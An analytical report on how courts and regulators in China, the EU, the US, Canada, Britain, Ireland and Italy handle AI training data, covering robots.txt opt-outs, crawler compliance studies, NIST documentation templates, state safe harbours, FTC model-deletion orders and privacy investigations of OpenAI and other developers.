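Chinese judges have applied unfair competition law to disputes over robots.txt. In 2012 Qihoo 360 launched a search engine that took pages from Baidu's encyclopedia and question-and-answer sites, although Baidu's robots.txt file allowed only certain named search engines. Baidu sued for 100 million yuan.

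The Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court ruled in 2014 that following robots.txt was part of the accepted business ethics of the search industry. It found that Qihoo had competed unfairly and awarded Baidu 700,000 yuan. But search companies had signed a self-regulation pact in November 2012 under which a site that blocks a search engine should give a proper reason. Baidu gave no proper reason when it refused Qihoo's request to change its robots.txt file, so the court rejected the rest of Baidu's claim.

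In a later dispute, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued the social media platform Weibo for blocking its crawler. A lower court agreed that the block was unfair competition. The Beijing High People's Court reversed the decision in 2021, reasoning that the search industry's expectations of open access did not extend to other uses and that Weibo could generally decide whose crawlers to admit. AI training is one of those other uses, so the ruling should make it easier for Chinese websites to refuse AI crawlers.

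China's revised unfair competition law, passed in 2025, bans companies from obtaining other people's lawful data by improper means, such as circumventing technical measures. A judge may have to decide whether ignoring robots.txt qualifies, much as Judge Stein did. In the scraping cases that Ye and colleagues describe, courts usually ask whether the scraper replaced the platform's own service, which is harder to show for a language model than for a rival app. GB/T 45654's ban on collecting off-limits data is more direct because it mentions robots.txt by name.

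### Whether crawlers obey

An IETF report on a workshop about AI crawlers found that the crawlers differ considerably in how they treat robots.txt because their operators had not coordinated.

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Wenger and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 self-identified bots in Duke University's web logs over 40 days. The researchers changed the robots.txt file in stages, from asking crawlers to slow down to asking them to stay off the site entirely. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file.

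The logs cover one institution, and crawlers may behave differently on a newspaper's site. The study probably also overstates compliance, because operators that plan to ignore the rules have reason to disguise their crawlers as ordinary browsers. The internet company Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity did this. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose rules barred all crawlers, asked Perplexity's service about them, and received detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the findings, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, but anyone can repeat the experiment.

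Many people who would like to opt out never send a signal. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) discusses a survey of 203 professional artists, mostly illustrators, 75 per cent of whom wanted to block AI crawlers. Yet on website platforms that offer a setting to block them, only a small share of sites use it. The researchers recruited artists through Discord channels and social networks, so the survey may overstate how many artists in general want to block crawlers. It still suggests that a developer should not read a missing opt-out as consent.

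### Checking at the door and inside the corpus

A site owner can check compliance in the server's log, which records the time, page and network address of each request, along with the name the crawler gave. If GPTBot downloads robots.txt and then fetches a page that the file disallows for it, the log shows the breach. Names are easy to fake, but several large operators publish their crawlers' network addresses, so an owner can tell a real GPTBot from an impostor.

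A regulator could test whether crawlers obey opt-out signals by setting up many ordinary-looking websites, each with a folder that the signals close to crawlers. If a crawler ignored the signals on 1 per cent of the sites it visited, 300 such sites would catch it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The AI Office could run this test without the developer's cooperation, and few other training data duties can be checked that way. The test would miss crawlers that hide their identity unless the investigator could trace them by other means.

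Opt-out signals in robots.txt don't work once the pages are in a corpus, because developers usually keep only the extracted text and the signal is in a separate file. To check a page, an auditor has to find out what the site's robots.txt file contained on the day of collection. China's assessors face this problem with their sample of 100 items. Common Crawl makes the check easier because it archives the robots.txt files that its crawler fetches.

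Even then, those files may not show whether a developer obtained text that a publisher tried to withhold from it. Suppose a newspaper blocked GPTBot in 2023 but forgot CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. CCBot could collect the articles, and OpenAI could then take them from Common Crawl's archive without GPTBot visiting the site. OpenAI would have the text even though every crawler had followed the newspaper's instructions. A judge as strict as those in Amsterdam might find that the newspaper had made no valid reservation against anyone but OpenAI.

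Copies cause a similar problem. If the article also appears on five forums with no restrictions, crawlers that obey every rule will still collect it five times. The developer then removes duplicates and keeps one copy, recorded under a forum's address. An auditor who checks that address will find that crawling was allowed, so finding the article in the corpus does not prove that anybody ignored the newspaper's robots.txt. The newspaper could still have a legal claim, because Article 4 lets rights holders reserve the use of their works, and robots.txt can only block addresses. No court has settled whether a reservation on the owner's site covers copies elsewhere.

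A publisher that opted out in 2024 may have pages in a corpus from 2021, when its site was open to crawlers. Article 4 could favour the developer because it lets developers keep copies for as long as mining requires. But each new training run probably involves copying the pages again, and it is unsettled whether the later opt-out applies to that new copying.

A developer could solve the first of these problems by storing each site's robots.txt file with the pages collected from that site. At 5 kilobytes per file, a crawl of ten million domains would add about 50 gigabytes, far less than the pages themselves take up. RFC 9309 does not require this, because its drafters were concerned with how a crawler behaves during a visit, not with proof years later.

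An opt-out signal would have to attach to the work itself to cover copies. A Commission-funded study of whether the EU could run a registry of opt-outs found that existing mechanisms were often fragmented and in many cases "insufficiently effective in practice", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a commentary on the study, argues for fingerprinting. Software would compute a compact code from the content of each registered work, and developers would check every item in a corpus against the registered codes, wherever they had found it.

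An auditor could then check a corpus by sampling it, as China's assessors do for personal information. A match would start an inquiry rather than prove a breach, because the developer might hold a licence for the item. The registry would need a way to stop people from registering works they don't own. Text fingerprints are also less reliable than those of images or music, because a light edit can change them. The registry would help only rights holders who registered, and the artists' survey suggests many would not.

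## NIST's voluntary documents and the laws that refer to them

The United States has no general federal law on AI training data and no federal office with powers like those of the EU's AI Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, runs tests and writes technical guidance, but it cannot inspect AI developers, demand their records or fine them. Its documents are binding only when something else makes them so, as when a statute requires federal agencies to use its encryption standards. For AI, Colorado and Texas tried a softer approach, giving companies that follow NIST's guidance a defence if the state sues them.

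### What the AI framework covers

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size and sector. It lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for when it builds or uses AI. The outcome closest to training data is that the organisation has identified and documented considerations about "data collection and selection (e.g., availability, representativeness, suitability)".

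The maker of the fictional hiring tool would easily satisfy this, because it identified its shortage of data on women over 50 and documented both the shortage and a manager's decision to accept it. A competitor that never counted anything and wrote one paragraph calling its data suitable would be almost as hard to fail, because the framework doesn't define what the documentation must contain. It also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

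In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile that covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. Several concern training data, such as recording its origin and checking it for privacy violations and copyright infringement. One reads "Document training data curation policies, to the extent possible". Another recommends policies on the "minimum quality of data", but the profile doesn't specify a minimum. An auditor could find that a company has no such policy, but the company could answer that NIST only suggested one.

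Neither document contains anything like the Chinese rule that at most 160 of 4,000 sampled items may be bad. NIST would not regard that as a defect, since it wrote both for organisations to choose the parts that suit them. The lack of such a rule becomes a problem when a legislature makes following the documents a legal defence, because a court then has to decide whether a company followed them.

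### A template with some requirements in it

NIST's newest document on the subject comes closer to something an auditor could use. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft released in July as NIST AI 300-1, offers templates for describing datasets and models to the public. Unlike the framework, the draft contains "shall" statements. Amironesei and Dunietz stress that these only define what a company must do before it can claim conformity and are not federal rules.

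The dataset template has seven main fields. An annex contains a stricter version, the default profile, which divides the fields into dozens of subfields.

| Field | What it covers | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, creator | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks, limitations | Optional | Recommended in some cases |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, rights holders | Optional | Required in some cases |
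| Composition and provenance | Contents, sources, processing | Recommended | Required |
| Evaluation | Quality tests, known risks | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended in some cases |
| Governance | The provider's own policies | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer can conform to the basic template with a single line that identifies the dataset and its version. The default profile requires composition and provenance, but under the draft's conventions a required main field only has to contain something. The subfield for data sources is only recommended, and those for the dataset's size, sampling procedure and means of acquisition are optional, so an entry such as "Text from websites and books" would probably be enough.

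Some of the conditional subfields are more demanding. A provider must describe personal information if it knows that the dataset contains any, though a provider that never checks avoids this duty. It must also include a risk analysis if somebody has publicly documented harm and traced it to the dataset or a similar one. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, the image dataset from the Hamburg case, contained links to suspected child abuse images. Documentation of LAION-5B without a risk analysis would therefore fail, and an auditor could determine this from public information alone. It is less clear which other collections of image links count as "similar".

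The draft is weak on accuracy. Under its clause on correctness, documentation "should" be factual, which is only a recommendation, so a form with every required field filled in might conform even if the answers were wrong. The subfield most useful for catching errors, which holds a cryptographic hash, is also optional. A hash is a short code that software computes from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector with access to the files could recompute the hash to confirm that the dataset is the one the provider described.

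Developers of language models can mostly avoid the dataset template. The default profile for models only recommends linking to documentation of the training datasets, and it lets developers relax the dataset requirements for information they cannot reveal. A developer could therefore claim conformity for its model without naming any dataset. The EU's summary form leaves developers a lot of room to be vague, but they have to submit it.

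Anyone may write a stricter profile that makes optional fields required. A hospital association could require consent procedures, for instance, or a legislature could name a particular profile in a law. Amironesei and Dunietz add that a certification scheme can treat the recommended fields as required. The July draft is probably more useful to regulators as a base for such profiles than in its present form.

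### The comments and the path to a standard

NIST first circulated the idea in its *Extended Outline* (2025), published that September. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised the flexible templates but wanted less prescriptive language. He asked NIST to drop items such as model size and the types of algorithm used. He also warned that detailed documentation of training datasets could breach licensing contracts and "expose organizations to increased litigation risk". The litigation argument is candid, since copyright plaintiffs need exactly those details. BSA (2025), a software industry group, asked for a tiered approach and better protection of proprietary information.

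According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the civil liberties group wanted the outline to cover whole AI systems as well as datasets and models, because many risks arise from how components interact. It also asked NIST to distinguish between data for pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and to have developers disclose any overlap between training and test data.

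Business got most of what it asked for on the strictness of the wording, though the letters may not be the reason. Only one of the seven main dataset fields is required. The items Richards wanted removed are still there, but the developer can leave them out. The July draft partly meets the Center's request about stages of training, because it recommends a separate entry for each use of a dataset. It still excludes whole systems, on the ground that documentation practices for them are less mature.

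In *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, supports using profiles to adapt the templates to sectors such as finance and healthcare. It also recommends testing the templates with companies outside the technology sector. Such trials would be a good test of whether a bank and its auditor understand the templates' fields the same way.

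NIST calls the document a zero draft because it comes before a standards body's formal work. NIST says it picks a topic, publishes a concept, collects comments, revises the text and then submits it to a standards organisation. Comments on the July draft closed on 16 September 2026, and the next version may be the final one. NIST will then hand it to INCITS/AI, the American committee that takes part in the international work on AI standards at ISO and IEC. If that committee proposes the text and the international subcommittee accepts it, experts from many countries will negotiate it. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" at that stage.

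NIST announced the project in March 2025. International standards often take about three years from proposal to publication, so a finished standard is unlikely before 2029. Until then, a company can claim to conform only to a draft.

### What developers write when nobody makes them

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, NIST researchers Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) compared current practice with the templates. They collected model cards, the description pages that developers write for their models, from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. On 22 December 2025 the library held about 2.3 million models, and roughly 754,000 of them, a third, had no card.

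Bajcsy and Keyrouz then compared the headings on some of the cards with those in the September 2025 templates. They counted a card as matching if at least a quarter of one heading's text appeared in a template heading. They call this the lowest bar for compliance.

| Cards compared | Number of cards | Match the dataset template | Match the model template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | 56% | 54% |
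| Models with up to 100,000 downloads | 92 | 35% | 35% |
| Every 100,000th model, ranked by downloads | 16 | 31% | 44% |

Most ordinary cards therefore did not share even part of one heading with the dataset template. Cards for popular models did better by about 22 percentage points, but the margin of error is around 18 points because there were so few cards. On another measure of similarity, the 15-point gap could be due to chance.

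They also tested whether models with better cards get more downloads. Among ordinary models, the rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, so differences in the cards account for only about a tenth of the differences in download rank. Among the most popular models, there was no correlation. The market apparently does little to reward developers for documenting their models well.

The study's comparison of individual words is less reliable. It found that 28 words in the templates, including "available", "number" and "base", never appear on any of the 1.6 million cards. This cannot be right and suggests a fault in the text processing. The cards' most frequent words are more informative. The top two are "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's blank template fills each empty field with the phrase "More Information Needed". If so, a great many developers left the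 template blank.

The study does not measure compliance, because the developers had no reason to follow NIST's outline and most of the cards predate it. But its results resemble what happened with the EU's summary template, which large developers ignored until the AI Office could fine them.

### The defence in Texas

Texas has the clearest surviving link between an AI law and a NIST document. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations.

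The act sets no quality requirements for training data. If the hiring company sold its tool in Texas, it would probably not break the act no matter how few older women its records included, because an unequal result is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate. The provision closest to a training data duty bars developers from treating a face photo on the internet as consent to capture someone's face geometry, unless that person posted it. But Texas exempts AI training from its biometric consent law, except for systems used to identify particular individuals. NIST's documents do not affect either rule.

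NIST's documents matter when a company discovers its own violation. A defendant may not be found liable if it learned of the violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review defence requires the company to substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 presumably qualifies as one.

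The Texas Legislature did not define substantial compliance. A company that had taken 150 of the profile's 200 or so suggested actions, but none of those on training data, could argue that it had substantially complied. The attorney general could reply that the skipped actions were the ones that mattered, but the profile doesn't rank its actions or make any of them compulsory. NIST could also change the defence without a vote in Texas, because the act refers to the latest version of the profile. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the main framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

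The defence is also oddly generous in that it doesn't mention fixing the violation. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in its summary *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, reads the defence as covering any violation that the company discovers by one of these routes. On a literal reading, a company could find a problem, carry on and still escape liability, though a judge might well refuse to read it that way. The question may seldom arise, because the attorney general must give written notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within 60 days.

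The act improves access to evidence. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the type of data the developer used for training, the system's known limitations and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The attorney general would then be able to learn that the hiring tool was trained on past applications, and could probably ask for the counts by age and sex.

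### How Colorado's defence disappeared

Colorado's 2024 AI Act connected NIST to a much more substantial duty, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to document how they governed their training datasets and how they examined data sources for suitability and bias, much as Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires.

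NIST's framework had two roles in the law, according to the National Law Review. It helped define what counted as a reasonable risk management policy, and it formed part of a defence in court. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, described the defence as open to companies that cured a violation or complied with a recognised framework. The act actually required both, so following NIST's framework would not have protected a company that left the violation in place. This was stricter than the Texas version, but a court would still have had to decide what it means to comply with a document that has no requirements.

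No court ever did, because the Colorado AI Act never took effect. The legislature had postponed it to 30 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), companies complained that it was too burdensome, and xAI sued to block it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it temporarily, and the federal court made that agreement an order. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new bill, told CBS News that the earlier law had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

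The new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the defences. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the loss of the defences matters less than it seems. They mainly protected companies against a duty that no longer exists, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to cure a violation. Complying with the new law is not a defence under other laws, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination.

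Little remains of the training data duty. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to describe the categories of training data, "to the extent known", to the businesses that use their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date. The hiring company could comply by writing "past job applications, including age, sex and work history". It would not have to count the applications from women over 50 or disclose that they made up only 6 per cent of the total.

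An inspector could at least check whether the description exists, and the penalty for a violation is up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Colorado's attorney general can also issue rules under the law, and could base a form on NIST's dataset template so that buyers can compare descriptions.

### Whether any company has used such a defence

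No company is publicly known to have relied on a NIST-based defence in an AI case. Colorado's defence never took effect. Texas's is less than a year old and matters only after the attorney general sues. Older safe harbours offer little guidance, and Ohio's, which covers data breaches, seems to have produced very few reported judgments since 2018. Since July 2025, Tennessee has offered a similar defence to companies whose privacy programme follows NIST's separate Privacy Framework. This defence could matter to a developer that trains on its customers' personal data.

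The defences could have an effect even without court cases. An attorney general may decide not to sue a company that produces extensive NIST paperwork, and lawyers may advise clients to adopt the framework as a precaution. Outsiders would see neither effect, and neither would necessarily improve the data, because a company can produce the paperwork without changing its dataset.

### The FTC's deletion orders

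The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has not used any AI standard when forcing companies to destroy AI models. It mostly relies on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, it had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them.

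The FTC's 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, rested on the federal children's privacy law. The company's weight-loss app Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any models built with it.

These cases were easier to decide than a dispute about representative data because neither required a threshold. The FTC compared what Everalbum had promised with what it had done, and for WW it asked whether parents had consented. The agency can also demand documents, and deletion removes the benefit of breaking the law. Deletion matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and Everalbum paid nothing.

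Deletion also has limits as a remedy. Both cases ended in settlements, so no judge has ruled on how far it can go. The company under order identifies the affected models itself and reports under oath that it has destroyed them. Paravision said at the time that its latest model already used none of the app's data, so the order may have had little effect on the company.

The orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Read literally, that wording would require a developer to destroy a language model trained on ten billion pages if a single page was unlawful. The FTC has not publicly tried this, and it might well accept filtering or retraining instead.

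In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products it had built from that data. No later FTC order is widely known to have required a company to destroy an AI model. The FTC's case against Workado, which ended in a final order in August 2025, concerned training data. Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text. The order bars unsupported claims about accuracy but lets Workado keep the model.

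The Workado case suggests how the FTC could make NIST's documentation template partly enforceable without a new law. If a developer falsely claimed that its published dataset description conformed to the template, the claim could be a deceptive practice. The FTC has brought dozens of similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary EU-US privacy scheme. This approach would cover a developer that lied about its data, but not one that left the optional fields blank without making a false claim.

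When the FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, it also explained that a service needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to others for AI training. Companies had until April 2026 to comply. An investigator can check for a consent record much more easily than they can judge whether data is "suitable".

How much any of this deters developers depends on who the FTC commissioners are. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, partly because it found that the order burdened AI innovation. That case did not concern training data, but a company still bound by a deletion order could ask the FTC to set that order aside too.

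## Privacy regulators that acted without a standard

The FTC had to rely on consumer protection law because the United States has no general federal privacy statute. Canada, Britain and the EU have such laws, and these cover training data whenever it describes identifiable people. Since 2023 their regulators have pressed nearly all the large AI developers over personal data in training sets, but without a technical standard to measure the companies against. China's internet regulator could cite a standard, GB/T 35273, when it summoned Alipay in 2018.

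The laws use general terms. Under the GDPR and its near-identical British version, developers that scrape the web usually claim legitimate interests as their legal basis. To do so, they must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and not override the interests of the people the data describes. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls the GDPR "principled" legislation that lets organisations devise their own procedures if they respect its basic principles. Canadian laws start from consent and also require a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

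European regulators have strong powers to enforce these terms. They can demand records, inspect premises, order a company to delete data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. But they lack an agreed test for whether a training set complies.

### Canada's findings on OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating ChatGPT in April 2023, and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month. They published their findings on 6 May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

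Most of the evidence came from OpenAI, which made long written submissions through its lawyers, let the regulators interview employees, and supplied the results of its internal evaluations. The regulators also tested the chatbot, but they do not mention sampling the training data.

| Duty | What the regulators found | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what is necessary | OpenAI scraped forums and social media with too little filtering | How much personal data is too much |
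| Consent | OpenAI relied on implied consent for scraped pages and users' chats | What people would reasonably have expected |
| Openness | Its notices did not make clear that forum and blog posts could become training data | Whether an ordinary reader would understand them |
| Accuracy | It had tested answers on subjects such as maths and history, but not answers about individuals | Little, because no such test existed |
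| Access, correction and deletion | It acted only if it could verify that the data related to the person asking | How much effort a company owes |
| Retention | It released the models before it had a final deletion policy | Little, because no final policy existed |
| Accountability | It launched ChatGPT before dealing with accuracy and retention | Little, because the dates settled it |

The bottom rows suggest that a regulator can do quite a lot without a standard. For example, it doesn't need a threshold to establish that a company has no retention schedule. OpenAI kept its scraped data, in its own words, "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models", which sets no limit.

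Consent was a harder issue. More than 99 per cent of the pre-training data came from crawling publicly accessible sources, and OpenAI argued that it could infer people's consent to training on this data. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan commissioners disagreed, because many of the pages contained sensitive details, such as people's health or political views, and few people who posted on a forum at the time would have expected a company to train a language model on the post. Canadian law exempts "publicly available" information from consent, but regulations limit the exemption to certain kinds of source, such as telephone directories. OpenAI had not claimed the exemption, and the commissioners thought its sources were too varied to qualify.

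The commissioners were less critical of training on users' chats. They accepted that this served a legitimate need and that OpenAI had reduced the risk by filtering personal details from them. They still held that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

The regulators found that OpenAI collected too much personal data, citing the scale of the collection, the sensitivity of the data and the weakness of OpenAI's filters. This finding needed a measure more than any of the others, but the regulators did not specify how much personal data would have been acceptable. Another developer therefore cannot tell from the finding whether its own corpus would comply.

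### Why the four regulators reached different results

The four regulators investigated together but applied four different laws. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found the complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI's changes and promises would satisfy federal law if it kept them. Quebec's regulator reached the same result on the purpose of the collection, individual rights and accountability, but considered the problems with consent and retention unresolved. It made no findings on openness or accuracy because its law differs on those points. It also held that the default settings should have kept chat users' conversations out of training.

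The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta were the strictest. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. They welcomed OpenAI's improvements but considered them insufficient, because the provincial statutes are more specific than the federal law and leave less room for a flexible reading.

Taken literally, this conclusion makes any model trained on the open web unlawful in two provinces. The commissioners in both provinces can issue binding orders, but they joined the other two commissioners in making recommendations and monitoring whether OpenAI keeps its promises. ChatGPT remains available in both provinces. When no large developer can meet a duty, a regulator must either ban the product or tolerate the breach, and so far the commissioners have tolerated it.

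A technical standard would not have resolved this disagreement, because better filtering of names does not meet a legal requirement for consent. A standard could have helped the federal commissioner much more, since his conclusion depended on whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough.

### What OpenAI changed

During the investigation, OpenAI built a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in scraped and licensed data before pre-training. It now uses the same tool on users' chats. It also adopted formal retention policies, added web search so users could check answers against sources, and began publishing information about how accurately its models describe people.

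OpenAI also promised that by 6 August 2026 it would explain its data sources more plainly and warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that it may train on their chats. By 6 November it was to provide people's data in a more readable form and report on its controls over old datasets. It must send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter until it has met all its commitments. These deadlines are much easier to check than the original finding that it collected too much data.

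The filtering tool matters most for training data, and Dufresne concluded that it would "significantly limit" the personal information in OpenAI's datasets. The overview gives no error rate for it. If a tenth of the pages in a corpus of ten billion contained personal details, and the filter cleaned 95 per cent of those pages, 50 million would still contain them. An auditor would expect to find personal details on about 400 of 4,000 random pages before filtering and about 20 of 4,000 afterwards, so checking the company's figure would take a few days' work. Somebody would still have to decide whether personal details on one page in 200 are acceptable.

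Dufresne also took into account that the public now knows more about AI training, which has changed people's reasonable expectations. This is a sensible reading of the law, but it creates a problem for enforcement. The practice becomes more familiar the longer an investigation takes, so scraping that broke the law when OpenAI did it may be easier to defend by the time a regulator reports. OpenAI benefited from the delay, whether or not it caused any of it.

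The regulators' findings had no effect on the models they examined, because OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not feasibly "untrain" a model, because training adjusts billions of parameters and the model contains no separate copy of each document. When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI instead blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them from future training.

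Even this works only if OpenAI can verify that the details belong to the person asking. Suppose a woman with a very common name learns that the corpus probably included an old forum post about her illness under that name. If no email address or phone number links the post to her, OpenAI will tell her only that her name appears in the data and will not block or filter the post.

The regulators did not make OpenAI destroy the old datasets either. OpenAI may keep them as a historical record for scientific purposes if it does not train on them, whereas the FTC made Everalbum delete both its data and its models. The regulators also had unequal enforcement powers. The federal commissioner, Dufresne, cannot issue binding orders under the privacy statute and would have had to take OpenAI to court. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators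 into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), he used the result to argue for modernising the country's privacy laws.

### Britain's engagement with ten developers

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) relied on persuasion rather than a formal finding. In January 2024 it began a five-part consultation on how data protection law applies to generative AI. The consultation drew over 200 responses, and the ICO summarised it in *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), an ICO executive director, described "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data.

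The ICO then set up a programme in 2025 to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

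The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, let people exercise their rights, and show safeguards that "materially reduce risk" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). An official can read a document to check that a developer has identified a lawful basis. "Materially" has the same weakness as "significantly" in Canada, because it doesn't specify a starting point or an amount.

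The ICO sorted the companies' commitments into three groups: clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Few details about individual companies are public. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and now explains its separate purposes for processing their data at each stage of development. Apple has promised to describe its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters in its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, the record in which a company weighs its own purposes against people's rights.

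Both examples concern descriptions of the data rather than its contents. Apple could meet its promise without removing any pages from its corpus, though an official who knows what its filters are meant to exclude can at least ask whether they exclude it. Outsiders mostly cannot compare the other eight companies' promises with results, and have to rely on the ICO, which is monitoring those companies.

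The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and it has raised the problem with the government. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO has taken positions on the lawful use of sensitive data and on whether a model can itself contain personal data. Heaton's *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026) notes that the problem of removing a person's details from a model trained on them remains unresolved. None of the ten companies is known to have withdrawn or retrained a model because of the ICO's work.

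The xAI investigation covers the company's use of personal data for Grok and the chatbot's potential to produce sexualised images and video. As in China's enforcement campaigns, regulators have responded more forcefully to harmful output than to what a training set contains.

### Supervision and court action in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its September 2026 report covers the supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 by the Commission's unit for multinational technology companies. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company shows the regulator a planned product, the regulator recommends changes, and the company can fix problems before it processes any data. The Commission compares this process to a regulatory sandbox. It also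 reports a significant rise in AI cases, partly because of generative AI.

The report groups the Commission's observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, and has a separate chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls. Documentation matters more in this kind of supervision than in an ordinary investigation because, before launch, there are no complaints from users and perhaps no finished dataset. The regulator has little to examine apart from the company's own risk assessments, and if those are vague, it has almost no evidence.

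The best-known example is Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission and went ahead in May 2025. By then it had given users longer notice, a simpler objection form and clearer information, and had updated its risk assessments and its measures for filtering the data. The Commission also asked for a later report on how well the measures worked. A German consumer group tried to stop the training, but the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused an injunction a few days before it began. The court took the preliminary view, based on the GDPR alone and without a standard, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

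The Commission can also act quickly against a company that has already started. X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts since May 2024, using a setting that was on by default. The Commission applied to the Irish High Court in August, and within days X agreed to suspend its use of the data. X made that commitment permanent in September. Grok stayed available, and in April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether the training had been lawful. The Commission could stop the use of the data quickly because it only had to show that people's rights were at urgent risk, not that X had broken the law, which takes far longer to decide.

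### Italy's block and its cancelled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of a legal basis for training among other reasons, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

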